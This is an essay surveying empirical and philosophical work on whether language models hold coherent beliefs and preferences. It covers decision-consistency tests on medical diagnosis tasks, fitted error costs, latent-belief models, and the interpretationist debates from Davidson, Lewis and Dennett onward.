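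Their monotonicity condition requires decisions to shift in a consistent direction as the stated probability rises. If diagnosing and ruling out are the only options, the model must diagnose the disease at least as often at 60% as at 40%. When the model can also defer, each decision has a score for how much more valuable it is if the patient is ill than if the patient is healthy, and the average score must never fall as the stated probability rises. Suppose diagnosing scores 1, deferring 0.4 and ruling out 0. A model that always defers at 30%, and splits evenly between diagnosing and ruling out at 50%, has average scores of 0.4 and 0.5, so it passes. The researchers don't have to know the scores, because a program searches for any set that meets the condition.

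Both conditions follow from a broad theory of near-rational choice. Yamin and colleagues consider choosers that set their choice frequencies to maximise expected utility minus a penalty that depends only on those frequencies. With different penalties, this covers every random utility model, and also systems that trade off utility against staying close to a default policy, as many language models learn to do in training.

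For these choosers, evidence about a patient affects the decision only through the belief. When the chooser has the same belief about several patients, any difference in decisions is due to chance and can't be related to who is ill. This gives the sufficiency condition.

Comparing the choice frequencies at beliefs of 40% and 60% that the patient is ill shows why monotonicity also follows. Each set of frequencies maximizes expected utility minus penalties at its own belief, so swapping the two sets can't raise the total across both beliefs. The swap leaves the sum of the penalties unchanged, so it can't raise total expected utility either. The frequencies at 60% must therefore favour decisions that do better when the patient is ill at least as much as the frequencies at 40% do.

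The conditions are also sufficient. If a model meets both, then some near-maximiser that holds the stated beliefs would produce the same data. The proof uses a theorem from convex analysis to find a penalty that makes the observed frequencies optimal at every belief. A chooser that follows these frequencies also matches how often the model's decisions are right, because the decisions contain no further information about the disease. So without further assumptions about the model's utilities or noise, no other test of the same data could show that the stated beliefs are false, although a model that passes might still be misreporting its beliefs.

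### What the two conditions still assume

The near-maximisers' utility can depend on the decision and whether the patient is ill, but not on anything else in the evidence. Yamin and colleagues impose this limit because otherwise a utility function could reward whatever decision the model made for each patient, and any data would fit. But the limit makes this a joint test of the model's stated beliefs and the assumed form of its utility. Suppose a model's utility penalises missed cases more heavily in older patients, so it diagnoses them more readily at the same stated probability. If it also underestimates how often older patients are ill, its decisions will be related to the disease among patients with the same stated probability. It will then fail the sufficiency condition even if it reports its beliefs honestly.

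The conditions can't determine the scale of the beliefs. When a patient is either ill or healthy, both conditions depend only on how the stated probabilities rank the patients. A treatment system could therefore act on a belief that illness is 20% likely whenever it states 50%, and the test would not detect this as long as its stated probabilities ranked patients in the same order as its beliefs.

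A model could also pass by guessing. Yamin and colleagues point out that a model that makes random decisions and states random probabilities meets the sufficiency condition. It also satisfies the weak form of monotonicity, because its choice frequencies don't change with the stated probability and so never move in the wrong direction. A strict rise in the average score is therefore more informative.

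### Results on four diagnosis tasks

Yamin and colleagues tested GPT-5 at high and minimal reasoning levels, and also tested DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. All three models now have successors. The tasks were to diagnose structural heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and colic in crying infants, with 200 cases per task.

All 16 combinations of model and task failed the sufficiency condition. To measure the size of the failures, the researchers predicted who had the condition, first from the stated probability alone, then from the probability and the decision. Adding the decision reduced the squared error of the predictions by an average of 15% for Llama and 5% to 6% for the other models. The improvement was clearly above zero in only 8 of the 16 combinations.

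The models did better on monotonicity. The average score clearly rose with the stated probability in 9 combinations. In another 6, the data were also compatible with no strict rise, and Llama violated even weak monotonicity on the fever task. No model showed a clear rise on diabetes.

Noise in the reports may explain some of the sufficiency failures. When the researchers repeated a question, the stated probabilities had a standard deviation of about 10 percentage points. If a model has a stable belief about each patient but its reports scatter around that belief, its decisions will contain some information that a single report lacks. The model would then fail the sufficiency test even if its reports were right on average.

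Yamin and colleagues also checked whether the stated beliefs depended on the stakes. Under Savage's theory, changing the prize should not change which event someone chooses to bet on, a condition the group calls prize independence. The group told the models it would score each probability by its squared error, which rewards honest reports. When the stakes changed, the probabilities from DeepSeek and both versions of GPT-5 moved no more than they usually did between repetitions. Llama's moved by about 22 percentage points, more than twice its usual variation.

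A model's decisions can follow its stated probabilities even when those probabilities are inconsistent with each other. For example, the chance that a patient is ill should equal the average of the chances for smokers and non-smokers, weighted by how likely the patient is to smoke. The models typically missed such averages by much more than a statistical program trained on the true probabilities did. The models that did well on the decision tests didn't necessarily do well on this consistency test.

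### Fitting the costs of errors

In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) used the same tasks and models to estimate the models' preferences. They treated each stated probability as the model's belief, then found the disutilities of a missed case, a false alarm and a deferral that best explained its decisions, assuming logistic noise. Only the ratios between these disutilities are meaningful, since doubling all of them along with the noise would leave the choice frequencies unchanged.

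They then calculated the best decision for each patient, given the stated probability and the costs, and counted how often the model had made it. They did the same with the costs that the models reported when asked directly:

| Model | Matches using the costs it reported | Matches using fitted costs | Matches using fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
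| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

The fitted costs have an advantage because the researchers fitted them to the decisions they are supposed to match. They can also score high when a model rarely varies its answer. The researchers note that some models almost always deferred, and a low enough deferral cost fits that pattern whatever the model believes. Still, most of the costs that the models reported match their decisions poorly. On the diabetes task, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning reported costs that matched none of its decisions, while the fitted costs matched 98.6%.

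The fitted ratios also depend on the scale of the stated probabilities, which the group's earlier conditions can't check. Suppose a model treats patients when it believes the probability of disease is at least 20%, but states 50% for patients at that threshold. The fitted ratio would imply that the model considers the two errors equally bad, when it considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. When Yamin and colleagues added random noise to the probabilities, or separately averaged five reports for each patient, the typical ratio changed by only a few percent. But neither check would reveal a model that consistently overstates its probabilities.

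They also told the models the cost of each error before asking for probabilities. These costs shouldn't affect a belief about a patient. The resulting probabilities differed from the usual ones by 11 to 22 percentage points, compared with 9 to 11 between repetitions of the usual question. The fitted costs stayed broadly similar for three of the models but changed considerably more for Llama.

This fit assumes state-independence by giving deferral the same cost whether or not the patient is ill. But waiting may well be worse for an ill patient. If a model accounts for this, it will defer less often as illness becomes more likely, and the fit must attribute the change to the other costs or to noise.

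### Predicting the effect of a changed prompt

If a model's beliefs are separate from how bad it considers each error, researchers should be able to change one without affecting the other. Yamin and colleagues tested this with two kinds of prompt. One specified how bad each error was, and the other gave the true probability that the patient was ill.

For the cost prompts, they replaced the fitted costs with the stated ones, kept the model's beliefs the same and calculated how much better an ideal decision-maker would do. The predicted improvements correlated with the actual ones at 0.56. This somewhat supports the separation, but a model whose original decisions suit the stated costs badly has more room to improve whether or not the separation is valid. It would be useful to compare these predictions with ones based only on how badly the original decisions did under those costs.

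A test on the probability prompts replaced the model's beliefs with the true probabilities and kept the fitted costs. The predicted and actual improvements correlated at −0.26, so the method failed to predict the effect of correcting the model's beliefs.

Yamin and colleagues then refitted the costs to the decisions the models made after each change. The correlations rose to 0.91 for the cost prompts and 0.75 for the probability prompts. Because the new fits use the decisions they are meant to explain, they are not predictions, but they help explain the failure. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly, so a prompt meant to change only beliefs also changed the models' apparent preferences.

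### One belief behind sixteen answers

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, allow for noisy reports by treating a belief as a hidden quantity that affects many answers. They tested nine models on three kinds of case:

- whether a patient has chronic kidney disease,
- whether a player in the party game Werewolf is secretly a werewolf, and
- which of two versions of a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

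The researchers asked a model 16 questions about each of 500 cases of each kind. Three asked how likely the event was: one for a number, one for a choice from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and one for a range of probabilities. The other 13 asked for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to screen the patient. The researchers inferred a single number for each case, called the latent belief, and tested whether it could predict answers they had left out.

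A single number can reproduce any set of answers if nothing restricts how it does so. Sixteen yes-or-no answers have 65,536 possible patterns, and an observer could simply number the patterns from 1 to 65,536. Smolin and Wilder prevent this with three restrictions:

- Once the latent belief is fixed, the answers to different questions must be independent of each other.
- The chance of a "yes" must rise with the latent belief, following a logistic curve whose position and steepness are the same for all cases.
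- The numerical probabilities that the model states must equal the latent belief on average.

They fitted the curves on some cases and tested them on others. For each test case, they inferred the latent belief from the three likelihood answers and predicted the 13 decisions, then inferred it from the decisions and predicted the likelihood answers. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked 80% to 95% of pairs of cases correctly, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Less capable models were much harder to predict.

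The latent belief also predicted answers to unfamiliar questions. The researchers fitted their model to two kinds of case and two ways of describing the stakes, then tested it on a third kind of case with a third description. For the most capable models, the fit explained roughly 60% to 80% of the variation in these new answers. A fit that had captured only how a model answers particular prompts would not have done this.

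A second latent number would improve the predictions if the cases differed in some other way that mattered, for instance if a model were more cautious about certain patients regardless of how likely they were to be ill. Smolin and Wilder added one and found almost no improvement. More flexible response curves didn't help either.

They also found that, in the strongest models, a single stated probability measures the latent belief well, capturing over 90% of its predictive power above chance. Given the latent belief, these models' decisions usually added little information about the true answer. Together with the variation in repeated reports, this makes noise a plausible explanation for some of the sufficiency failures in the diagnosis tasks, although Smolin and Wilder used other models, other tasks and a different measure.

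Some of the variation in a model's stated probabilities comes from the reasoning it writes before it answers. Smolin and Wilder had Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 reason about a case several times, then asked for several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the probabilities for a case came from differences in the reasoning. A model that states a probability in one conversation and makes a decision in another may therefore have different beliefs in the two, and a test that compares the probability with the decision will count this as inconsistency.

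### Using stated stakes to check the scale

The requirement that stated probabilities match the latent belief on average gives that belief a scale, but it assumes that the model doesn't consistently overstate or understate. Twelve of the decision questions provide a separate check, because they tell the model when to say yes. They do this in three equivalent ways. For example, a question may ask the model to

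- screen the patient if the probability of disease is at least 20%,
- treat a missed case as four times as costly as a false alarm, or
- consider a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point if not.

In all three versions, someone who maximises expected points or minimises expected cost should switch to "yes" when their belief reaches 20%. In other versions, the switch comes at 5%, 10% and 33.3%.

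Smolin and Wilder compared these figures with the latent belief at which each model actually switched. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models they report in detail, came closest to the correct figures and was largely unaffected by the description. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were less accurate. Weaker models often required a higher probability to accept a bet than to make the equivalent decision in another form. Smolin and Wilder note that risk aversion could explain this, so it isn't necessarily a mistake.

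The check can distinguish a belief of 20% from one of 50%. A model that acted on 20% whenever it stated 50% would appear to follow an instruction to act at 20% only when its latent belief reached 50%. But the model may compare the stated threshold with the number it would report, rather than with whatever guides its decisions when nobody mentions a probability. The bets and cost ratios make this less likely because they don't state a threshold, although a model that reasons before answering can easily calculate one.

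### Testing whether a model can use given payoffs

Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, supplied the payoffs throughout. They described 200 cases from 20 datasets, on subjects such as finance, medicine and equipment failure. For each case, they used five pairs of error costs and eight ways of presenting those costs, including insurance, betting and trading. The six models were versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 with between 2 billion and 12 billion parameters.

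The researchers first asked for a probability from the evidence alone. In a new conversation, they added the payoffs and asked for a probability and a decision together. This let them separate two failures: changing the belief when only the stakes had changed, and making a decision that didn't follow from the belief in the same answer.

Without written reasoning, the models contradicted their stated beliefs in a quarter to a half of their decisions. Random decisions would contradict them half the time. Their beliefs also shifted when payoffs appeared, by 16 to 24 percentage points after an adjustment for sampling noise. Written reasoning reduced the rate of contradictions to 5–8% for three of the models, but did much less for the others.

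Yamin and colleagues then trained the models on examples that combined each model's own original belief with the decision that maximised expected utility. When they reasoned in writing, three of the trained models misapplied the payoffs in fewer than 2% of cases with familiar presentations. The models did worse on unfamiliar presentations. Those that answered without reasoning still made errors in 16% to 43% of cases when a whole class of presentation was missing from the training.

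These experiments test whether a model can apply someone else's utilities. A model with no preferences of its own could get a perfect score by doing the arithmetic correctly, and a model with coherent preferences could fail by making arithmetic errors. This is especially clear from the training, which teaches the calculation that the test checks.

In another part of the study, the researchers left out one or both costs and counted any decision as an error, because the correct decision depended on the missing information. Among models that answered without reasoning, accuracy at identifying which costs were missing, if any, was only 11% to 43% before training. In their study of fitted costs, the researchers instead treat decisions made without stated costs as evidence of what the model itself cares about. Such a decision may therefore reflect the model's own preferences, or just a failure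 to notice that it needed more information.

Researchers could estimate how a model itself weighs missed cases against false alarms by combining prompts with and without payoffs. For each patient, they would first state how bad a missed case is relative to a false alarm, and vary this ratio to find where the model switches from withholding treatment to giving it. A switch at a ratio of four implies that the model gives the patient a 20% chance of being ill, and a switch at a ratio of one implies 50%. They would then ask about the same patients without stating a ratio. If the model treats patients it gives at least a 20% chance of being ill, it behaves as if a missed case were four times as bad as a false alarm. If its threshold is 50%, it behaves as if both errors were equally bad.

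This design relies on the model's beliefs staying the same when payoffs appear, but the small models' beliefs changed. It also requires the model to replace its own penalties for errors with the supplied ones. A model that added the supplied penalties to the weight it already gives to missed cases would switch too early, and the researchers would overestimate its certainty of illness.

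## Whether rationality is built into having preferences

All these experiments attribute preferences, and often beliefs, to a language model to test how coherent they are. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, Jessica (2026) recounts a talk whose speaker plans to infer models' utility functions from their stated beliefs and medical decisions. Someone in the audience objects to the word "beliefs", because it isn't clear that language models have any. The speaker replies that it isn't clear what people's beliefs are either, or whether they are consistent.

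The speaker's reply treats having beliefs and being consistent as separate matters, which several philosophers deny. According to interpretationism, having beliefs and desires consists in behaving in ways that are well predicted by attributing beliefs and desires that make the behaviour rational. An observer who finds preferences in a set of choices has therefore already found the choices largely rational. If interpretationism is right, the interpretive scheme does assume some rationality, as the circularity objection claims, but this is not a fault, because anything less rational would have no preferences to measure.

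### Davidson's comparison with length

Donald Davidson compared measuring attitudes with measuring length. Suppose someone measures three rods and finds that the first is longer than the second, the second longer than the third, and the third longer than the first. We would suspect that the ruler was faulty or that one of the rods had shrunk. We wouldn't conclude that length is intransitive, because transitivity is part of what we mean by "longer than". Davidson thought that consistency is likewise part of the concepts of belief and desire.

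He argues that an interpreter can't identify attitudes one at a time. Whether taking a kayak shows a preference for kayaks depends on what the person thinks a kayak is, and the evidence for that depends on what else they want, believe and mean by their words. The interpreter has to attribute a whole set of attitudes together, and can choose between sets only by how well the attitudes make sense of one another and of the behaviour. The interpreter can recognise a person's mistakes only against a background of things the person gets right. If someone seems to believe that kayaks are alive, eat grass and win races, it is better to interpret those beliefs as being about horses.

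In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974), Davidson describes one of his own choice experiments, in which people made every pairwise choice from a small set of options, then faced the same pairs again in later sessions, with no feedback. The options were complex enough that people couldn't remember their earlier answers. Cycles gradually disappeared, and after six sessions everyone was close to perfectly consistent. When Davidson combined all the sessions and counted the option chosen more often in each pair as the preferred one, there were almost no cycles. He took this to suggest that people had consistent values from the start and that their choices came to express them better.

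Another possible explanation of the result is that people formed a ranking during the first few sessions, and the later sessions then dominated the totals. But the example still shows that an interpretationist treats a few cycles much as a surveyor treats a few bad readings.

Transitivity is part of the concept of length, but that doesn't guarantee that everything people try to measure behaves like a length. Someone might try to rank football teams by an underlying strength, using which team usually beats which as evidence. If Reds usually beat Blues, Blues usually beat Greens and Greens usually beat Reds, and most of the league is like that, they should conclude that no single quantity decides the matches. Similarly, on Davidson's view, even if preferences are mostly consistent by definition, a given system might not have any.

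### Lewis and Dennett

David Lewis reached a similar position from a theory about what mental words mean, as Elliott (2021) explains in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*. Lewis held that "belief" and "desire" name whatever states play certain roles in common-sense psychology. Beliefs respond to what people see and hear, and beliefs and desires together produce choices. Lewis thought that this common-sense theory, once tidied up, looks much like expected utility theory combined with the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. He called decision theory "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons".

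An interpreter in Lewis's sense starts from the physical facts about a person and looks for a scheme that matches physical states, such as brain states, with mental ones. In a good scheme, the physical states must cause one another in roughly the way the theory says the matching mental states do. The scheme must also attribute beliefs and desires of a kind that people can have. The best scheme is the correct one, and if several tie for best, there is no fact about which is right.

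Lewis doesn't need Karl to be rational all the time. In his later work the theory describes typical agents, so a brain state counts as a desire for coffee if it usually has the effects of one, even if its effects in Karl are currently unusual. The theory can also be an idealisation. Elliott's summary is that an approximate fit is enough, since any psychology general enough to be useful will be wrong in detail.

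In *Intentional Systems*, Daniel Dennett (1971) considers how an opponent might predict a chess computer's moves. The opponent could in principle work from the computer's circuits or program, but it is far easier to assume that the computer wants to win and ask which move would be best. Dennett defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can at least sometimes explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. A thing is therefore an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

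Attributing beliefs to the computer is a strategy for predicting its behaviour. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of Dennett's view, says that once the observer is specified, how well this strategy works is an objective matter. It depends on whether the behaviour contains a pattern that the strategy captures, so the observer doesn't simply decide whether the computer has beliefs.

### The interpretationist case for language models

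Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman apply the view to chatbots in *What Does ChatGPT Want?* (2025). Under their definition, which Smolin and Wilder quote, a system has a given set of beliefs and desires exactly when assuming that it has them and is rational predicts its actions "sufficiently well".

In a comment on the Substack pauldfr, Goldstein explains why he doesn't regard such beliefs as make-believe. He compares them to tectonic plates, which are real because the best geological theory uses them to explain what geologists observe. He argues that the data in psychology are behaviour, so beliefs and desires exist if and only if they belong to the best theory of behaviour. He and Lederman call this view objective interpretationism. It doesn't require the system to contain structured internal representations, such as a stored sentence for each belief.

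The view also requires less of a system than people often suppose. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, emphasise that on an interpretationist account very simple creatures could have attitudes, and that having them doesn't require consciousness or intelligence. They apply the account to the puzzle of how a language model can coin a new name and use it to refer to something. A library can't do this, since its books refer only to what their authors had in mind. The puzzle has a simple solution if a language model has intentions of its own.

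Other philosophers set different conditions. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, look at internal representations as well as dispositions to act. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* uses the term "representationalist" for the approach that searches for underlying representations that could constitute beliefs and desires. A system could satisfy Goldstein and Lederman's definition and fail a representationalist one if its answers fitted a rational pattern but nothing inside it corresponded to the beliefs in that pattern. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that language models can't plausibly have the intentions their words would need in order to have literal meaning. If so, a model that answers "A" hasn't stated a preference. An interpretationist will reply that we attribute both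 intentions and meanings to make sense of a pattern of outputs, so nobody can rule out the intentions before looking at the pattern.

One part of Goldstein and Lederman's view makes existing experiments harder to interpret. Goldstein says it is misguided to look for one set of beliefs and desires for a whole model, because each conversation is roughly its own agent. Most of the pairwise experiments ask every question in a new conversation. If the model chooses a horse over a kayak in one conversation, a kayak over $10 in a second, and $10 over a horse in a third, then on this view three agents have made one choice each, and none of them is incoherent. By the same reasoning, a transitive set of answers would show that thousands of agents agree, presumably because they share their training. That would still be a discovery about the model, but it would be like finding that a population has uniform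 tastes.

The evidence so far is mixed on whether to count agents this way. Smolin and Wilder found that a model's answers about a case after one piece of reasoning helped predict its answers about the same case after a different piece of reasoning, but answers that followed the same reasoning were usually better predictors. So whatever shapes the answers carries over only partly between conversations.

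### Being representable and being so

Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, argue against the idea that a representation theorem can establish what beliefs and utilities are. Such a theorem establishes only that a chooser can be represented as maximising expected utility. This doesn't show that the chooser actually does so, just as a bank machine can be represented as a human teller without being one.

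Meacham and Weisberg's main example is Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty. His preferences, which they understand as dispositions to behave, stay the same. Holmes is now confident that a certain action would put Irene Adler in danger, and he wants her in danger, but he acts to keep her safe. The theorem takes only his preferences as input, so it yields the beliefs and utilities he had before the blow.

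A defender could say that such a mind is impossible. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this adds a claim connecting beliefs and utilities to preferences, which the theorem doesn't supply. If this is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. People violate expected utility theory in Allais's problems and show preference reversals. They also drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. An observer can always say that a bargain on groceries is a special pleasure, but if utility includes every impulse and habit, it is only what remains of preference once belief has been taken out.

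If the claim is instead a definition, the advice to maximise expected utility becomes empty. If "utility" means the number the theorem assigns, then people who violate the theorem's conditions, as most people do, have no utilities, and anyone who has utilities maximises expected utility automatically. Meacham and Weisberg consider reading the advice as "have utilities", but that doesn't help someone choose, because every option maximises expected utility for some combination of beliefs and utilities.

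The same gap undermines a common argument that people ought to maximise expected utility. The argument is that rational preferences meet the theorem's conditions, so a rational person maximises expected utility. But the theorem supports only the conclusion that a rational person's preferences are those some expected-utility maximiser would have, and Holmes's preferences still meet that standard after the blow.

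Interpretationists can accept much of this, because preferences are only part of their evidence. Holmes's remarks about Adler and the expression on his face when she escapes would be evidence that he has Moriarty's desires. Lewis can go further and allow Holmes's strange state, since Holmes may be in brain states that normally produce Moriarty's behaviour but fail to do so in him.

The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Meacham and Weisberg also point out that the claim that people approximately maximise expected utility is trivially true if "approximately" is loose enough. They propose that the claim is interesting only if no other theory at the same level of abstraction describes people better, and they argue that theories such as prospect theory and the rank-dependent theories do. An interpretationist can reply by loosening the standard of rationality and treating one of those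 theories as the systematic version of common sense, but this works only if the looser standard still rules out some choosers.

### The same preferences with different beliefs

Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, shows that a person whose preferences meet the theorem's conditions can also be represented as having beliefs that break the laws of probability. For any event with probability p, let the strength of belief be

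b = 9p + 1

so that impossibility has a strength of 1 and certainty a strength of 10. If illness has a probability of 20% and health 80%, the strengths are 2.8 and 8.2. They add up to 11, although the person is certain that the patient is either ill or healthy, so the strengths aren't additive as probabilities are.

Zynda pairs these beliefs with a different rule of choice. For each possible state, multiply the utility of the outcome by b and then subtract the utility once:

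value = sum of (b × u − u) = sum of 9p × u

This is nine times the expected utility, so it ranks every option in the same order, and no choice could distinguish the two descriptions. For example, a prize with a utility of 1 if the patient is ill is worth 1.8 under this rule and 0.2 under expected utility. The same prize with a 30% chance is worth 2.7 under this rule and 0.3 under expected utility.

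An interpretationist can reply that Zynda has only changed the scale, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, and that both descriptions are of the same beliefs. Both rank illness as less likely than health and predict the same bets. But on this view, whether the beliefs are additive depends on which rule of choice the observer pairs them with. Preferences alone can't establish that the chooser has probabilities and maximises expected utility, rather than having Zynda's beliefs and following his rule.

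### Different desires behind the same choices

Elliott defends a more radical claim of Lewis's, that choices and sensory evidence together fall far short of determining Karl's beliefs and desires, even if he is perfectly rational. An interpreter can change the beliefs and desires together so that the changes cancel out. Suppose a woman gives money to a distant charity and never hears what it does. On one interpretation, she thinks the money will probably feed children, and she wants them fed. On another, she thinks it will probably buy saucers of mud, and she wants that. The gift is rational on both interpretations. If she says that she hopes the children eat well, an interpreter who favors the second can treat the remark as another action and reinterpret its meaning to match.

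Lewis's answer was to limit what people can believe and want. He allowed only the most eligible systems of belief and desire, which excludes any with a basic desire for distant saucers of mud. So rationality in the narrow sense of fitting means to ends isn't enough to settle an interpretation, and the interpreter also has to assume that the ends are sensible.

This seems to conflict with the theorems of Ramsey and Savage, which derive a single set of probabilities from choices. Elliott argues that there is no real conflict, because the theorems represent choices in a way that an interpreter starting from physical facts can't assume. Anandi Hattiangadi and Orri Stefánsson likewise argue, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* (2021), that an interpreter can't use existing representation theorems to get from the physical facts to the mental ones. For example, an experimenter who records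 a language model's printed "A" as a choice of a horse over $10 has already assumed that the model took the letter to stand for the horse.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann (2018) prove a related result in *Occam's Razor is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*. They divide a chooser into a reward, which says how good things are, and a planner, which turns any reward into behaviour. Suppose someone takes a horse whenever the alternative is a kayak. At least three pairs produce this behaviour:

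- a rational planner that picks the highest reward, with 1 for the horse and 0 for the kayak
- an anti-rational planner that picks the lowest reward, with −1 for the horse and 0 for the kayak
- an indifferent planner that takes the horse whatever the reward is, with a reward of 0 for everything.

More observations don't help, because the three pairs can be built to agree in every situation. Simplicity barely separates them either. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. A program for any pair that generates the behaviour becomes a program for the behaviour itself by adding one fixed instruction, to run the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. But pairs like the three above are hardly more complex than the behaviour. The indifferent planner just follows it, and the other two need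 only a reward for matching it or for departing from it. Their programs are therefore longer than the simplest possible pair's by at most a fixed amount.

A realistic account, in which someone likes money but is overconfident, also has to specify which actions are mistakes. This probably makes it more complex, so a preference for simplicity may count against it.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the outcome, and not on the menu or the action, helps with part of the problem. No rational planner can then produce a strict cycle, so the hypothesis that the planner is rational becomes testable. But the hypothesis that the planner is anti-rational passes and fails exactly the same tests. To exclude it, an observer must assume that preferences are related to something besides choice, for example that people tend to regret their mistakes or usually say what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann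 call these normative assumptions. Davidson's interpreter makes one from the start, since a person who always does what they least want to do can't be understood as wanting anything.

### Preferences as choices or as causes of choice

Many economists avoid these puzzles by denying that preferences are states of mind. On this behavioural reading, to prefer a horse to a kayak is simply to choose the horse, or to be disposed to choose it. Mentalists hold that the preference is a mental state that helps to cause the choice. One of them, Daniel Hausman, defines a preference as a total comparative evaluation, a judgement that weighs everything the person considers relevant.

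Hausman's best-known argument concerns Romeo, who kills himself because he thinks Juliet is dead. Romeo chose death when he could have had a life with Juliet, but he didn't prefer death to that life. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, defends the behavioural reading and can accommodate this case. She allows that the observer must describe the options consistently with the chooser's beliefs, so Romeo chose death over life without Juliet. This description depends on beliefs about the options, but not on desires.

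Thoma's main argument starts from ordinary explanations of choice, which cite broad desires, such as wanting some coffee. The outcomes in decision theory are more detailed because they have to include everything that affects the choice, for example drinking coffee in the morning, when not running late, with enough left for a flatmate. A mentalist must attribute a separate attitude towards each of these outcomes, and Thoma thinks people often have no such attitudes, especially when they choose without much reflection. She would use decision theory to summarise the pattern of choices, and then infer the broader desires from that pattern. This behavioural reading also applies to any consistent chooser, whatever its psychology, which makes it useful for studying pigeons and rats.

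Suppose a language model reliably chooses A over B, B over C and C over A. On the behavioural reading, its preferences are cyclic, and there is no hidden ranking that the choices could fail to reflect. A coherence test checks only whether the decision theory describes the choices, so it presupposes nothing about the model's mind. But passing the test can't support Mazeika and colleagues' claim that models have "genuine internal utilities", because on this reading the utilities only summarise the choices.

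A mentalist has more explanations to consider when a model's choices are cyclic. The model might evaluate the options cyclically, or it might have a transitive ranking that some feature of the prompts overrides. A coherence test therefore jointly tests the preferences and their connection to the choices. Passing is evidence about internal states, but weaker evidence than it seems, because a stored list of answers copied from a transitive ranking would also pass.

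An interpretationist judges the cycle by the rest of the model's behaviour. The cycle is an isolated lapse if thousands of other choices fit one ranking, but if most of the choices form similar cycles, the model has no preferences among these options.

### How much fit is enough

Interpretationism makes some rationality a condition of having preferences, but it leaves open whether a particular system meets the condition. Goldstein and Lederman's definition requires the rational hypothesis to predict "sufficiently well", which it may fail to do. If it fails badly, then on this view the system lacks preferences of the proposed kind, rather than having thoroughly irrational ones.

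Accurate prediction also isn't enough to justify attributing preferences if a simpler hypothesis predicts equally well. Suppose a model always prints "A". The hypothesis that it wants whichever option comes first predicts every answer, but so does the hypothesis that it always prints "A", which doesn't mention wants. Meacham and Weisberg's requirement that no rival theory do better helps here because it replaces a vague question about fit with a comparison between hypotheses.

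Observers can also make the attribution stricter by requiring it to stay consistent over time, as *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) describes. If an observer attributes certain beliefs to a system now, then after new evidence arrives, the observer must be able to attribute to it the beliefs that result from updating the old ones by Bayes' rule. A system can fit some rational interpretation at each moment and still fail this condition.

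The constitutive claim also doesn't extend to every condition in decision theory. The cautious chooser who squares probabilities violates independence, but a risk-weighted theory predicts all of that chooser's decisions, so it would be strange to say that the chooser has no desires. Lewis thought common sense was close to expected utility theory, but his argument requires only a theory in which beliefs and desires lead to suitable choices. Someone can therefore clearly have preferences and still violate independence, and Allais's pairs test whether a chooser does. Transitivity is more central to having preferences, but an interpreter can still accept some violations of it, as Davidson's surveyor can accept some bad readings.

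Because the standard is loose, researchers could decide that models with poor fits have no preferences and exclude them. The remaining models would then look coherent partly because of the selection. Someone who reads that models with preferences are 95% consistent needs to know how many models the researchers excluded and whether they set the threshold before seeing the data.

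## Checking inferred preferences against independent evidence

Every method of inferring preferences from choices makes some assumptions, but researchers can still check whether the inferred preferences predict something that the inference didn't use. Similarly, astronomers inferred Neptune's existence from the orbit of Uranus, but they became convinced of it when they saw the planet through telescopes, because what a telescope shows doesn't depend on those calculations.

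A successful prediction is weaker evidence for the inferred preferences if something else could have produced the predicted behavior. If a language model prefers a horse to a kayak, the preference might affect its other A-or-B answers, its answers to open questions, the tasks it takes on and how hard it works to win a horse. A habit specific to A-or-B questions would affect only its answers to those questions.

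### Pairs left out of the fitting

The easiest check is to predict choices on pairs left out of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman held out 5% of the pairs for each model and subject, or between 459 and 701 pairs, and report an average accuracy of 94.4% on them. The held-out answers came from the same prompt as the ones used for the fit. High accuracy on them shows that one ranking describes the answers, but not what the ranking measures. For example, a program that always picked the outcome whose description came first in the alphabet would make perfectly transitive choices, and utilities fitted to enough of them would predict nearly all the rest.

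A model that chose alphabetically would fail another of Zhou and Ackerman's checks. In three of their four subjects, the outcomes involve saving a certain number of people or animals. The fitting program treats rescuing one giant panda and rescuing 60 as unrelated labels, yet the fitted utilities almost always rose with the number saved, with an average rank correlation of 0.9998 (1 is a perfect match). The models' answers must therefore depend on what the descriptions mean, although a model can understand outcomes well enough to rank them without wanting any of them.

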